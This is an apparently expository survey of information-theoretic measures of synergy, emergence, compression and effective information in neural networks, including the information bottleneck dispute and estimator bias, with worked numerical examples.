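Varley's results show how much the choice of redundancy function matters. His first test system has two unconnected units that switch between 0 and 1 at every step, so c is 1 bit. MMI gives a persistent synergy of 2 bits. A redundancy function based on which possibilities the sources rule out gives a persistent synergy of −0.415 bits and a persistent redundancy of 0.415 bits. Neither function gives the zero synergy that one might expect from unconnected units.

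Some combinations of the terms avoid the problem. Mediano and colleagues recommend a revised measure of integrated information, ΦR, which adds Red→Red back to the whole-minus-sum measure. For the two independent units, ΦR is 2c − 2c + 0 = 0, because the negative terms cancel the spurious synergy. They also computed ΦR with MMI and with a second redundancy function on 1,053 data sets from many fields, and the two sets of values had a rank correlation of 0.95. This is good evidence that ΦR is robust to the choice of redundancy function, but the comparison does not test Syn→Syn by itself.

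Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues use persistent synergy and persistent redundancy to locate what they call a synergistic core in language models. The example means that high persistent synergy between two heads is not enough to establish that they work together, though it doesn't show that the core is an artefact. One check is to compare the result with surrogate data, made by shifting one head's recording in time by a large amount. The shift preserves most of how well that head's past predicts its future but breaks its link to the other head, so any synergy that remains is the amount the measure returns even without a link.

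### Ψ, a test for a chosen macrovariable

ΦID describes units. To test whether a particular macrovariable V is emergent, Rosas and colleagues derived a simpler quantity:

Ψ = I(V;V′) − Σ I(Xᵢ;V′),

where V′ is the next value of V and the sum runs over all the units. A version of Ψ for small groups replaces single units with all groups of a given size. Ψ needs no redundancy function, since it contains only mutual informations between pairs of variables. If it is positive, V predicts its own future better than all the parts do even when their separate contributions are added up, which is sufficient for causal emergence in Rosas's sense.

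In the parity system, where each new row of bits keeps the old row's parity with probability 0.9, I(V;V′) is 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits. A single bit provides no information about the next parity, so every term in the sum is 0 and Ψ is 0.531 bits.

The parity also carries no information about any single bit of the next row. In *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems*, Sas, Rosas and colleagues (2026) state that causal decoupling occurs if Ψ is positive and V carries no information about the next state of any one unit. Downward causation has a separate test, Δ. For each unit, start with the information that V carries about its next state and subtract the information that each unit separately carries about that state. Δ is the largest result. In the system where unit 1 takes the exclusive-or of both units, Δ is 1 bit when V is that exclusive-or, but Ψ is 0 because the other unit's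 random value prevents V from predicting itself. A macrovariable can therefore have a strong effect on its parts and still fail the Ψ test.

### Why Ψ turns negative, and the corrections

Ψ subtracts each unit's information separately, so information that all n units share is subtracted n times. Suppose that every unit holds two bits. The first is the same for all units, and the second belongs to that unit alone. At each step the shared bit keeps its value with probability 0.9, and so, independently, does the parity of the private bits. Let V consist of the shared bit and the parity. V carries 1.062 bits about its next value, 0.531 for each component, and every unit carries 0.531 bits because it contains the shared bit. This gives

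Ψ = 1.062 − 0.531n.

The parity contributes 0.531 bits of synergy regardless of the number of units. But Ψ is already 0 with two units, −0.531 with three and about −4.25 with ten. So a negative Ψ in a network with hundreds of units is not evidence against emergence, especially when many units carry similar signals.

McSharry, Kaplanis and colleagues, in *Learning diverse causally emergent representations from time series data*, who train networks to find emergent macrovariables, add back the surplus:

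adjusted Ψ = Ψ + (n − 1) · min I(Xᵢ;V′).

The minimum is the MMI estimate of the information that all the units share. In the example it is 0.531 bits, and adjusted Ψ is exactly 0.531 bits for any number of units. But if an eleventh unit that holds only a private bit is added to the ten, the minimum and the correction both drop to 0, leaving Ψ at −4.25.

Sas and colleagues developed a series of corrections for such cases. The first restores the redundancy shared by all n units, and with MMI it is identical to the adjustment by McSharry and colleagues. The second also restores the redundancy within every group of n − 1 units, excluding what the first already covered. In the eleven-unit example, the ten units that contain the shared bit form one of these groups. The second correction adds 9 × 0.531 bits for this group, which brings Ψ back to 0.531. If two units lacked the shared bit, the analyst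 would need the third correction. With 1,000 units, the number of redundancy calculations rises from about 1,000 for the second correction to about 500,000 for the third.

The corrections also make the result depend on a redundancy function again, which Ψ was designed to avoid. In the earlier example of n independent units, each unit carries c bits about its own next state. If V is the full list of their states, V carries nc bits about its next value, each unit carries c, and Ψ is correctly 0. MMI again counts the units' separate contributions as shared, so adjusted Ψ is (n − 1)c. With ten units and c = 0.531, that is 4.78 bits of apparent emergence in a system without interactions. Unlike a positive Ψ, a positive adjusted Ψ is therefore not a conservative sign of emergence, particularly when V has several components that different units could supply.

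### O-information

For a group of three or more units, O-information gives a single number without a target, a macrovariable or a redundancy function. Rosas, Mediano and two colleagues introduced it in 2019. For n variables,

Ω = (n − 2) · H(X₁,…,Xₙ) + Σ [H(Xᵢ) − H(all variables except Xᵢ)].

A positive Ω means that redundancy dominates, and a negative Ω means that synergy does. For three copies of one fair bit, every entropy in the formula is 1 bit, so Ω = 1 + 3 × (1 − 1) = 1. Two fair bits and their exclusive-or have a joint entropy of 2 bits, and so do any two of the three variables, so Ω = 2 + 3 × (1 − 2) = −1.

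Riedl and Rosas describe O-information as a net balance that does not separate redundancy from synergy. If each of three units holds one bit from the copies and one from the exclusive-or system, Ω is 1 − 1 = 0, the same as for three independent units. Ω is also 0 for any pair of units, so it cannot replace ΦID in a pairwise analysis. It has no direction in time unless the analyst includes past and future states among the variables. Estimates from limited data can be biased.

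## Estimation errors and the information bottleneck dispute

The examples so far used exact probabilities. For a trained network, an analyst must estimate the amount of information, in bits, from recorded activations alone. Much of what researchers know about the pitfalls of doing so comes from a dispute that began in 2017 over whether networks compress their inputs as they learn.

### Infinite or constant information

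Most networks are deterministic, so the same input always produces the same activations. Let X be the input and T the activations of one layer. Knowing X leaves no uncertainty about T, and for discrete variables

I(X;T) = H(T) − H(T|X) = H(T) − 0 = H(T).

Suppose X is one of N distinct, equally likely inputs, and T is a layer's activations. If no two inputs produce exactly the same activations, T also has N equally likely values, and I(X;T) is log₂ N. With 4,096 inputs, this is 12 bits in every layer, before and after training. Even a layer with one neuron can carry all 12 bits, because a single real number can take 4,096 different values. Information about the label is also constant, because activations that uniquely determine the input contain all of its information about the label.

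Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, showed that inputs collide only for a negligible set of weights if the activation function is strictly increasing, as tanh is. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) extends the result to leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative inputs but keeps them distinct. Ordinary ReLU outputs 0 for every negative input, so it can merge inputs and reduce the information below log₂ N.

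In a deterministic network with continuous inputs, the information is generally infinite. Each time an analyst halves the width of the bins used to record a neuron's activation, the measured information rises by about 1 bit, and there is no noise to limit the increase. To get a finite number that changes during training, the analyst has to discard detail, either by sorting activations into bins or by calculating as if the network were noisy, and this choice determines the value.

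Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, illustrate the effect with a single tanh neuron. The neuron multiplies a standard normal input by a weight, and 30 equal bins cover its output range from −1 to 1. A weight of 0.1 keeps the activations in a few bins near 0 and gives 2.6 bits of binned information. A weight of 1 spreads them almost evenly over all the bins and gives 4.9 bits. With a weight of 10, most activations land in the two end bins, where tanh flattens out, and the binned information falls to 2.0 bits. It approaches 1 bit as the weight grows further. Weights usually grow during training, so the binned information rises and then falls, although the true information is infinite throughout. For a ReLU neuron, the binned information only rises, because the positive half of the activations spreads over more and more bins.

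Adding noise causes a different problem, because the measured information then depends on how the weights are scaled, even when the network computes the same function. If a neuron multiplies a standard normal input by w and the analyst adds noise of variance 1, the information is ½ log₂(1 + w²). Two successive weights of 1 and 1 compute the same function as weights of 10 and 0.1, but the middle layer carries 0.5 bits in the first case and 3.33 in the second. Saxe and colleagues conclude that such values can't serve as a common scale for comparing networks. The data-processing inequality can also appear to fail between layers, because noise added only to analyze one layer never reaches the next.

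### Fitting and compression

The information bottleneck, which Naftali Tishby and colleagues introduced in 1999, defines a good summary T of an input X as one that keeps information about a target Y and discards the rest. Finding it means minimising

I(X;T) − β I(T;Y),

where β sets how much information about the target is worth. Tishby and Noga Zaslavsky suggested in 2015 that the layers of a trained network approach such summaries.

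In *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) tested the idea on a task with 12 binary inputs (4,096 possible patterns) and a yes-or-no label. They trained 50 randomly initialised tanh networks, whose layers narrowed from 12 neurons to 2, and sorted each activation into one of 30 bins. The layers gained information about the label during the first few hundred epochs (passes through the training data), then lost information about the input over the following thousands.

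Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed this compression phase to random fluctuations in stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, which adjusts the weights after each small batch of examples. They believed compression was largely responsible for the absence of overfitting, but the networks they trained on only 5 per cent of the patterns lost information about the label as they compressed. They also recognised that mutual information is uninformative for deterministic functions and proposed treating the neurons' outputs as probabilities, but they calculated their published values by binning the outputs.

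### Saturation and clustering

Saxe and colleagues reran the experiment with the original code and found the same two phases. When they replaced tanh with ReLU, information about the input rose throughout training, and the networks still generalised well. Larger networks trained to classify handwritten digits from MNIST showed the same contrast under a different estimator. Even in the original tanh network, compression disappeared from most layers when Saxe and colleagues spaced the bins more tightly near −1 and 1. At full machine precision, information about the input stayed at 12 bits in most layers.

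They also tested whether randomness in gradient descent causes compression and whether compression improves generalisation. Tanh networks compressed about as much when each step used the entire training set, which removes the randomness. Tanh networks trained on 30 per cent of the data compressed while they overfitted. Compression was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for generalisation in these experiments.

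Networks can still discard some information. In a linear network with 30 relevant and 70 irrelevant inputs, information about the irrelevant inputs rose at first and then fell. Measuring total information about the input did not reveal this loss, because the total did not fall. The network discarded the irrelevant information while it was fitting the data, not in a later phase.

Goldfeld and colleagues added Gaussian noise to every hidden neuron, both in training and in use, which makes I(X;T) finite and well defined. An MNIST classifier made about 50 errors both without noise and with noise of standard deviation 0.05, but about 2,200 with a standard deviation of 0.5.

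One of their examples is a tanh neuron with four inputs, three from one class and one from the other. The four outputs start out identical. Training separates them, then pushes the three from the same class back together. If the inputs are equally likely, four distinct outputs carry 2 bits of information, while a cluster of three and a single output carry 0.81, so information falls as the cluster tightens. With stronger noise, the three outputs are indistinguishable throughout, and information only rises during the same training.

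The noisy version of the 2017 network behaved the same way, with information falling as inputs of the same class clustered. Constraining the weights to keep neurons from saturating removed both the clusters and the compression, and test accuracy was 98 per cent, compared with 97 without the constraint. Binned values also followed the clustering. The 2017 curves therefore recorded a real change in the geometry of the activations, but not a loss of information. Goldfeld and colleagues differed from Saxe and colleagues in finding compression in a small leaky-ReLU network and in a linear one, so saturation is only one way clusters can form.

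### Replies and discrete networks

Defenders of the compression claim replied that fixed bins had masked compression in other networks. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) adjusts the bins or noise to the activations and reports compression without saturation, but acknowledges that the values are highly sensitive to the estimation process. *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022), Shwartz-Ziv's thesis, lists further studies that observed compression with ReLU, one of which also found that bin size strongly influenced the result.

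Another approach is to study networks whose activations are already discrete. The bins are then part of the computation, and the information is finite without any extra assumption. *A Measure of the Complexity of Neural Representations* (Ehrlich, Schneider and colleagues, 2022) used such networks so that PID would be well defined. *Information Bottleneck* (Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen, 2021) used them to revisit the dispute. The output layer compressed in all of its experiments, but the hidden layers compressed only with some activation functions. The paper concluded that the 2017 results were not artefacts of binning, but that the critics were right that some networks do not compress.

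*Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* (Nothnagel and Geiger, 2026) shows that discrete activations do not solve the sampling problem. The usual plug-in estimator treats the observed frequency of each activation pattern as its probability. If all N samples have different patterns, it returns log₂ N whatever the network has learned. A layer of d on/off neurons has 2^d possible patterns, and by Nothnagel and Geiger's criterion, 10,000 samples are enough for about ten neurons and 800 for seven. Lorenzen and colleagues examined networks with 8-bit activations. Eight such neurons have 2⁶⁴ possible patterns, which would require roughly 10³⁵ samples. A layer that uses few of its possible patterns needs far fewer samples, but an analyst can't know in advance whether a layer does so.

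Nothnagel and Geiger trained 375 networks with on/off neurons and concentrated on layers small enough to measure. Most lost at least a quarter of their peak information about the input by the end of training. The rank correlation between final information and accuracy ranged from −0.76 to 0.86, depending on the task and architecture. A layer can have little information because it has discarded irrelevant detail or because it has failed to learn. In the examples they plotted, information was highest in the first epoch. They suggest that the initial rise seen in earlier studies came from small initial weights, which put real-valued activations in only a few bins. If so, binning affected the fitting phase as well as the compression phase.

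### The question in 2025 and 2026

Compression clearly occurs in some networks under some definitions. Current teaching material, such as *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026), no longer presents it as universal. Recent work mostly changes the quantity being measured. In *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) replace I(X;T) with a term based on synergy among the input features. They find compression for five activation functions, whereas the standard measure shows it only for tanh. They define synergy as the information that one feature and all the others carry together, minus what the feature and the others carry separately, averaged over features. By the equations of PID, this equals synergy minus redundancy. They still use bins, and a fall in their quantity does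 not show whether I(X;T) falls.

Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, extended the argument to language models. They scaled each internal vector to length 1, compared its direction with a set of random reference directions, and divided it among them in proportions that depended on a temperature setting. They then computed an entropy, using the average proportions as probabilities. On 10,000 samples of web text, the 7-billion- and 32-billion-parameter versions of the OLMo2 model first gained information about the output and then compressed, losing information about the input. The 1-billion-parameter version did not achieve this compression. Across 47 models, the ratio of output to input information correlated with benchmark performance at 0.52.

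Most of these results use a single token as X, not the full context, so I(X;T) can't exceed the entropy of the token. But if the vectors differ whenever the tokens do, the true value stays constant during training, just as for the 4,096 patterns. Changes in the estimate therefore depend on the temperature, which acts like a bin width. Conklin and colleagues say that they do not estimate the true entropy and intend the values for comparisons on the same data. The correlation with performance is evidence that the measure reflects something useful, but not that compression causes better performance.

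Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, avoid mutual information. They train a decoder to reconstruct a layer's input from its output and report the share of variance it recovers. In seven of nine image networks, this share fell from about 1 in the first layer to between 0.1 and 0.4 in the last, counting only layers whose filters cover more than one pixel. The result depends on the decoder, but this dependence is explicit, and rescaling the layer does not change the result for a linear decoder. Researchers also still use the information bottleneck alongside measures of emergence. For example, Rajpal and Goodman (2026), in *Emergent Generalization by Representation Learning in Artificial Neural Networks*, track a bottleneck loss in a recurrent network.

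### Checking an estimate

A value in bits means little without its noise model, which may be a set of bins, added noise or the network's own precision. Anyone reporting the value should also say whether that noise is present when the network runs. Repeating the calculation with several bin widths or noise levels shows whether a trend depends on one setting. The absolute size of the value usually depends on the setting. For effective information, Mattsson and colleagues found that the number of bins changed the height of their curves but not their shape.

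Every estimate from N samples should be reported with log₂ N, the largest entropy that N samples can give. In Goldfeld and colleagues' noise-free MNIST network, whole-layer entropy was about 13.3 bits in every layer and epoch, even with only two bins per neuron. This equals log₂ 10,000 for the 10,000 test images, so the constant value reflects the sample size. Repeating the estimate on half of the data is a simple further test, because a value that rises by about 1 bit when the sample doubles has not converged. A claim about networks in general needs results from at least one saturating activation function, such as tanh, and one unbounded function, such as ReLU.

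### Gaussian and copula estimators

Most synergy studies avoid bins by assuming that the activations are jointly normal. For two variables with correlation ρ, mutual information is then

I(X;Y) = −½ log₂(1 − ρ²),

and for groups of variables it is

I(X;Y) = ½ log₂[det Σ_X · det Σ_Y / det Σ_XY],

where each Σ is a covariance matrix and det is its determinant. Two units at two time steps require only a four-by-four matrix. The noise model is implicit: whatever scatter remains around the best linear fit counts as noise.

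The Gaussian estimator detects only linear relations, so it can miss synergy entirely. In the exclusive-or gate, every pair among the two inputs and the output has a correlation of 0, so the estimator gives 0 bits of synergy when the true value is 1 bit. A low estimate therefore does not rule out synergy of the kind that parity has. The estimator can detect synergy in sums. If Y is the sum of two independent standard normal inputs and noise of variance 1, each input carries 0.292 bits about Y and the pair carries 0.792 bits. With MMI as the redundancy function, the synergy is 0.5 bits.

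A Gaussian copula estimator relaxes part of the assumption. It replaces each unit's values by their ranks, converts the ranks to the corresponding values of a normal distribution, and applies the same formulas. This makes outliers and skewed activations matter much less, which helps with vector lengths because they can't be negative. But the estimator still misses exclusive-or relations and U-shaped ones, where one unit is active when another is very high or very low. Units that are often exactly 0, such as ReLU neurons, produce ties that the ranking has to break arbitrarily. For a single pair of units with continuous values, the copula formula gives a lower bound on the true information if the sample is large. But synergy is a difference between several such quantities, so its estimate can be too high or too low.

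Short recordings bias the estimates upward, because unrelated units never have a sample correlation of exactly 0 and the formula counts any correlation as information. For independent normal samples, the bias is about d₁d₂/(2N ln 2) bits, where d₁ and d₂ are the numbers of variables on each side. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues recorded responses of N = 100 tokens. At that length, the bias is 0.007 bits between two single units and 0.029 bits between a pair of units and their joint future. Subtracting the two single-unit terms leaves about 0.014 bits of apparent synergy in pure noise.

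Successive tokens are not independent samples, which increases the error. If two unrelated units each have a correlation of 0.9 between one step and the next, 100 tokens are equivalent to only about ten independent ones, and the spurious information between the units rises to roughly 0.07 bits. Ψ, by contrast, is biased downward because it subtracts a term for every unit. With 1,000 units and 100 independent samples, the subtracted terms together contain about 7 bits of bias, enough to make Ψ negative in a system with real emergence.

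Averaging estimates over many prompts or pairs of units reduces their scatter but not their bias, because each estimate is too high on average. Pooling the recordings before estimating reduces the bias, but it can create correlations between units whose average activity differs from prompt to prompt. Ranking units does not reliably cancel the bias, because the bias is larger for units whose activity changes slowly.

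## Measuring effective information from layer to layer during training

Marrow, Michaud and Hoel tracked effective information (EI) in small networks during training by setting a layer's activations at random and measuring how much information reached the next layer. Any information that reaches the next layer must then come from the random settings. This method can generate as many samples as the computer allows, whereas the length of a recording limits how well information can be estimated from it. *Entropy* published the study in December 2020; the preprint gives the first author's surname as Mattsson.

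### The procedure

The measurement covers one pair of neighbouring layers at a time:

1. Set every unit in the first layer to a random value. The units are independent of one another, and all values in a unit's activation range are equally likely.
2. Compute the activations of the next layer from the network's current weights.
3. Divide each unit's range into bins of equal width. The joint state of a layer is the list of bins that its units fall into.
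4. Repeat many times, count how often each pair of joint states occurs, and calculate the mutual information from the counts.

The result depends on the weights, the activation function and the bins, but not on any data set.

For a single connection, EI rises and then falls as the weight grows. Take two sigmoid units, whose activations lie between 0 and 1, with eight bins each and no constant added to the weighted sum. With a weight of 0.1, the receiving unit stays between 0.5 and 0.525 regardless of the sending unit's activation, so EI is 0. With a weight of 2.7, EI is about 1.6 bits. With a weight of 10, the receiving unit is close to 1 for most activations of the sending unit, and EI drops to 0.7 bits. Marrow and colleagues place the peak at a weight of e (about 2.72) for sigmoid units, coth(1) (about 1.31) for tanh and 1 for ReLU. They suggest that the largest weights may therefore not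 have the most causal influence.

### Sensitivity, degeneracy and the causal plane

When several units feed into the same target, their effects can interfere. To measure this, Marrow and colleagues split EI into two parts. Sensitivity is the sum of the EI of every connection taken by itself, as if the other connections did not exist:

sensitivity = Σ I(unit i; unit j), with only unit i set at random.

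Degeneracy is sensitivity − EI, and is meant to measure the information lost because connections overlap. Sensitivity plays the role that determinism plays in the EI of a Markov chain, since an ordinary network adds no noise of its own.

The causal plane plots each layer's degeneracy against its sensitivity, so each layer is a point that moves during training. EI is zero on the diagonal, where the two are equal. A layer that moves parallel to the diagonal keeps the same EI, and one that gains more sensitivity than degeneracy increases its EI.

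### Feedforward integrated information

Marrow and colleagues also wanted to know how much of a layer's influence is joint. The usual measures of integrated information were no help, because they are zero by construction in a network without feedback loops. A full information decomposition would have had too many terms. They therefore defined

φ_feedforward = EI − EI_parts,

where EI_parts is again a sum over single connections, but with all units in the first layer set at random together. The other inputs then act as noise on each connection.

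Four layers of on/off units show how these quantities behave. All values are in bits.

| Layer | EI | Sensitivity | Degeneracy | EI_parts | φ_feedforward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two units, each copied by its own target | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Target is on if either of two units is on (OR) | 0.811 | 2 | 1.189 | 0.623 | 0.189 |
| Target is on only if both units are on (AND) | 0.811 | 0 | −0.811 | 0.623 | 0.189 |
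| One unit, copied by two targets | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | −1 |

The OR layer behaves as intended, since either input alone controls the target completely but the two interfere with each other when combined. In the AND layer, neither input has any effect while the other is absent, so sensitivity is 0 and degeneracy is negative. In the last layer, the input's state can be recovered from either target, so no information is lost, yet degeneracy is 1 bit. The degeneracy of the causal plane therefore differs from the degeneracy of a Markov chain, which is high only when different states lead to the same effects.

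The layer in the last row has a φ_feedforward of −1 but no noise and no joint effects, so a negative value need not mean that joint effects are mostly noisy, as Marrow and colleagues interpret it. A theorem in *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality* helps to explain the −1. For discrete units set independently at random, the EI of a whole layer is never less than the sum of the information each source unit carries about the entire next layer. EI_parts can exceed EI only because it also adds up the targets one by one, which counts information twice when two targets duplicate it. A negative φ_feedforward is therefore evidence of duplication among the targets. The decomposition in the 2026 paper avoids this double counting by keeping the next layer whole, and it assigns the AND gate the same 0.189 bits of synergy. It does not yet separate out duplication on the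 target side.

The number of bins also affects φ_feedforward. Marrow and colleagues found that in a layer of 30 units feeding 30 others, EI_parts settled at about the same value for different numbers of bins, provided there were enough bins and samples. This makes sense because the other 29 inputs supply noise that finer bins cannot remove. The full EI has no such noise and keeps growing as the bins narrow. Finer bins therefore raise φ_feedforward, and can change it from negative to positive without any change to the layer's weights.

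### What the networks did

Marrow and colleagues trained networks on two standard classification tasks. For Iris, where the task is to identify a flower's species from four measurements, the layers had 4, 5, 5 and 3 units. For MNIST, the layers had 25, 6, 6 and 5 units. To make the calculation feasible, they shrank the digit images from 28 × 28 pixels to 5 × 5 and kept only the digits 0 to 4. The main networks used sigmoid units and plain gradient descent, for 4,000 epochs on Iris and 500 on MNIST. They did three runs per task, each from different random weights, and calculated every EI value from 10 million noise samples.

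EI changed most in the epochs when the loss, the error that training reduces, fell most steeply. Later, when training and test performance diverged, EI was generally flat in all layers. Networks with tanh units and those with ReLU units showed broadly similar changes.

On the causal plane, hidden and output layers often gained sensitivity first and degeneracy later, so their EI rose and then fell. Layers in the digit networks moved further and ended up further apart than those in the Iris networks, which stayed close to the diagonal. The digit networks also developed a higher φ_feedforward. Marrow and colleagues attribute both differences to the harder task, which requires sorting many images into a few classes and needs more joint effects.

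Marrow and colleagues then changed the depth of the digit network. Versions with one and five hidden layers reached the same accuracy as the original. The single hidden layer moved a long way across the plane, while all five layers in the deeper version barely moved. They conclude that the plane can reveal redundant layers.

### How strong the evidence is

The match between EI and loss is weaker evidence than it looks. With a fixed activation function and fixed bins, EI depends only on the weights. Gradient descent changes the weights most when the gradient is steep, which is also when the loss falls fastest. Almost any quantity calculated from the weights, such as their average size, should therefore change most at that time and flatten out later. To show that EI adds something, a study would have to compare it with a simpler quantity like this, which Marrow and colleagues did not do.

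The two networks also differ in size, which confounds the comparison between tasks. Sensitivity is a sum over connections, and the digit network has 216 while the Iris network has 60. The digit network's first layer alone has 150. If each of those had a weight near e, the layer's sensitivity would be close to 250 bits, while its EI could not exceed 18 bits, the most that six units with eight bins can hold. A layer with more connections can move farther on the plane whatever it learns. Training networks of the same size on both tasks would separate the effect of the task from that of the architecture.

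The result on redundant layers is suggestive, but all five hidden layers stayed still on the plane, so it did not show which ones the network could do without. A more mundane explanation is that the weights in the deeper network may have changed less, because gradients tend to shrink as they pass back through a stack of sigmoid layers. A plot of how far the weights moved would help settle this.

All of these comparisons are visual, with three runs per condition and no statistical test. To explain generalisation, which was the original motivation, the experiments would need networks that fit their training data equally well but generalise differently. Marrow and colleagues present the link between differentiated layers and generalisation as a hypothesis.

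### Why this was not a test of causal emergence

Marrow and colleagues calculated EI only for single units. They did not merge units or joint states into macrovariables and recalculate EI, so the study provides no evidence for or against causal emergence in Hoel's sense, even though it uses his measure.

Such a test would need a grouping for each layer, since the two sides of a connection have different units. *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality* allows this, as well as grouping only the source side. But in a layer with discrete activations and no noise, grouping only the source side almost guarantees a positive result. In the OR layer, merging the three input states that turn the target on leaves two macro-states, each with its own effect, and EI rises from 0.811 to 1 bit. In general, merging all input states that produce the same output raises EI to log₂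 k, where k is the number of possible outputs, unless all outputs were already equally common. The whole gain comes from the reweighting that critics of causal emergence object to. A useful test would therefore need to compare the trained network with an untrained one, or require macrovariables that remain meaningful over several layers.

### The cost of exact values

Six units with eight bins each have 8⁶ = 262,144 joint states, so ten million samples give an average of about 38 per state. Eight units have 16.8 million joint states, which is more than the number of samples. A layer of 768 units, the width of the vectors in the smallest GPT-2 language model, has 8⁷⁶⁸ joint states, or roughly 10⁶⁹³. With only two bins per unit, it would have about 10²³¹, still far too many to sample.

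Like other estimates based on counts, EI estimates are usually too high when there are too few samples. In the appendix to the preprint, Marrow and colleagues plot EI against the number of samples for layers of different widths, using eight bins. The estimate rises, then falls, and levels off by 10 million samples only in layers of up to six units.

The main text describes 10 million samples as enough for the networks in the study, but the first layer of the digit network has 25 units, which have 33.6 million joint states even with two bins each. With eight bins, practically every sample would be unique, and the calculation would return the entropy of the six receiving units instead of EI. This would inflate φ_feedforward in the digit networks, where the reported values are higher than in the Iris networks.

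EI_parts is much easier to estimate, because each term involves only two units and, with eight bins, 64 combinations. It still takes care, since a small upward bias in each connection adds up over a whole layer. With 256 bins, the estimate for the layer of 30 units sometimes needed millions of samples. Marrow and colleagues either doubled the sample until they expected another doubling to change the result by less than 5 per cent, or calculated EI_parts for 100,000 to 2 million samples and fitted the curve

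EI_parts(s) = A/s^α + C,

where s is the number of samples and C is the value that an unlimited sample would give. The method does not carry over to the full EI, whose estimate does not fall steadily as the sample grows.

### Later work on other networks

Since 2020, researchers have reduced the computation needed to approximate EI and have applied it to larger models, but none of the studies below compares the EI of a large network's units with that of a coarser description of the same units.

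Most of the methods that need less computation come from work that uses neural networks to find emergence in other systems. *Neural Information Squeezer for Causal Emergence* (2022) avoids counting states by treating a trained network as a channel with Gaussian noise. It calculates EI from the network's Jacobian, the table of how strongly each output responds to a small change in each input. The paper also warns of a trivial solution with high EI, in which the coarse-graining discards all information and the macro-state never changes. In *Finding emergence in data by maximizing effective information* (2023), Yang, Wang and colleagues trained networks to find the macrovariables with the highest EI. Because EI grows with the number of variables, they divide it by that number before comparing scales. Their method learned a single macrovariable from brain scans of people watching film clips.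 These studies compare EI at two scales of the brain or a simulated system, not of the network that models it.

*Dynamical Reversibility and A New Theory of Causal Emergence based on SVD* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2024) replaces EI with a quantity based on the singular values of the transition matrix, which describe how strongly the matrix stretches vectors in different directions. This quantity correlates strongly with EI in Boolean networks, cellular automata and complex networks. But computing it still requires the transition matrix, which has about 69 billion entries for six units with eight bins each.

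*Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality* is closer to the 2020 study because it measures a trained network under random inputs. The network, a multilayer perceptron, forecasts air pollution at monitoring stations in Hangzhou 12 hours ahead. Its ozone forecasts depended mainly on single inputs from a few stations, with a weaker synergistic effect from ozone and fine particles. The paper presents these values as properties of the trained network, not the atmosphere, because the network had no data on emissions, which drive both pollutants. The measurement covers the effect of inputs on forecasts but not the hidden layers. The paper leaves recurrent networks and transformers to future work because the method assumes that the next state depends only on the present one.

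For transformers there is a proposal but no measurement on a language model. Krasnovsky (2025), in *Measuring Uncertainty in Transformer Circuits with Effective Information Consistency*, wants to detect whether a circuit, a group of heads and MLPs that carries out some task, is working coherently on a given prompt. The score uses a Gaussian stand-in for EI,

EI_G(J) = ½ log₂ det(I + α JᵀJ),

where J is the Jacobian at the activations that the prompt produces, I is the identity matrix and α sets the strength of the imagined disturbance relative to noise. (Krasnovsky uses natural logarithms.) The calculation needs one run of the model plus some extra work on the Jacobians, so it is feasible for large models. However, it describes only small changes around one state, whereas EI covers the full range of settings.

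Krasnovsky's measure of emergence is the EI_G of the whole circuit minus the sum over its components, with negative results set to 0. It compares a whole with its parts rather than a coarse description with a fine one. It can also give odd results. With α = 1, a component that passes on a single number unchanged has an EI_G of 0.5 bits. Two of them in a row also have 0.5 bits together, so the difference is −0.5 and the score is 0. Two of them side by side, with their outputs added, have 1.16 bits together, so the score is 0.16 bits even though both components do the same thing. In a toy circuit with six nodes, the score fell as Krasnovsky added noise and made two parallel branches less alike. That simulation treated the two branches as the parts, although the definition sums over all components. Krasnovsky left tests on language models to later work.

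Two studies do compare a macro level with a micro level inside trained networks, but they use measures other than effective information. Chen and colleagues used mutual information to compare sequences with single tokens. Rajpal and Goodman calculated Ψ at every epoch in a recurrent network with a narrow trained layer. They took three summary variables of that layer as the macrovariable and the recurrent neurons as the parts. Ψ fell early in training and rose later, while the prediction error fell throughout. The recurrent connections were fixed, so the change in Ψ came from what the narrow layer learned to extract from the recurrent neurons.

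## Choosing between random noise and states the network visits

Measuring effective information (EI) requires setting a layer's units to random values, but real inputs never produce most of the resulting states. The natural manifold is the set of states that real inputs produce, and any other state is off-manifold. Suppose each of ten units stays between 0.6 and 0.9 on real data. If an experimenter sets each unit to a random value between 0 and 1, all ten land in that range only about six times in a million. Correlations between the units make it even rarer for a random setting to fall on the natural manifold.

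### A unit with a threshold

Suppose a unit fires when its input exceeds 0.5, and its input on real data always lies between 0.6 and 0.9. Under uniform noise from 0 to 1, the unit fires half the time, so the input carries 1 bit of information about whether it fires. On real data the unit always fires, so the input carries 0 bits.

Both values are correct. The 1-bit value measures how much the output would depend on the input if the input could be anything from 0 to 1, which is useful to someone who plans to control the unit. The 0-bit value measures how much the input's variation affects the output during the network's normal operation.

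Noise does not always give the larger value. If the threshold is 0.9 and the real input is 0.85 half the time and 0.95 the other half, real data give 1 bit and uniform noise gives 0.47 bits.

### Noise needs a range

"Maximum entropy" specifies a single distribution only after the analyst states the constraints. *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* defends the uniform distribution as the most reasonable choice without prior information. This works for a finite list of states or for a sigmoid unit, whose range is fixed. An unbounded variable has no uniform distribution, because the entropy keeps growing as the range widens. If the analyst fixes the variance instead, the maximum-entropy distribution is normal.

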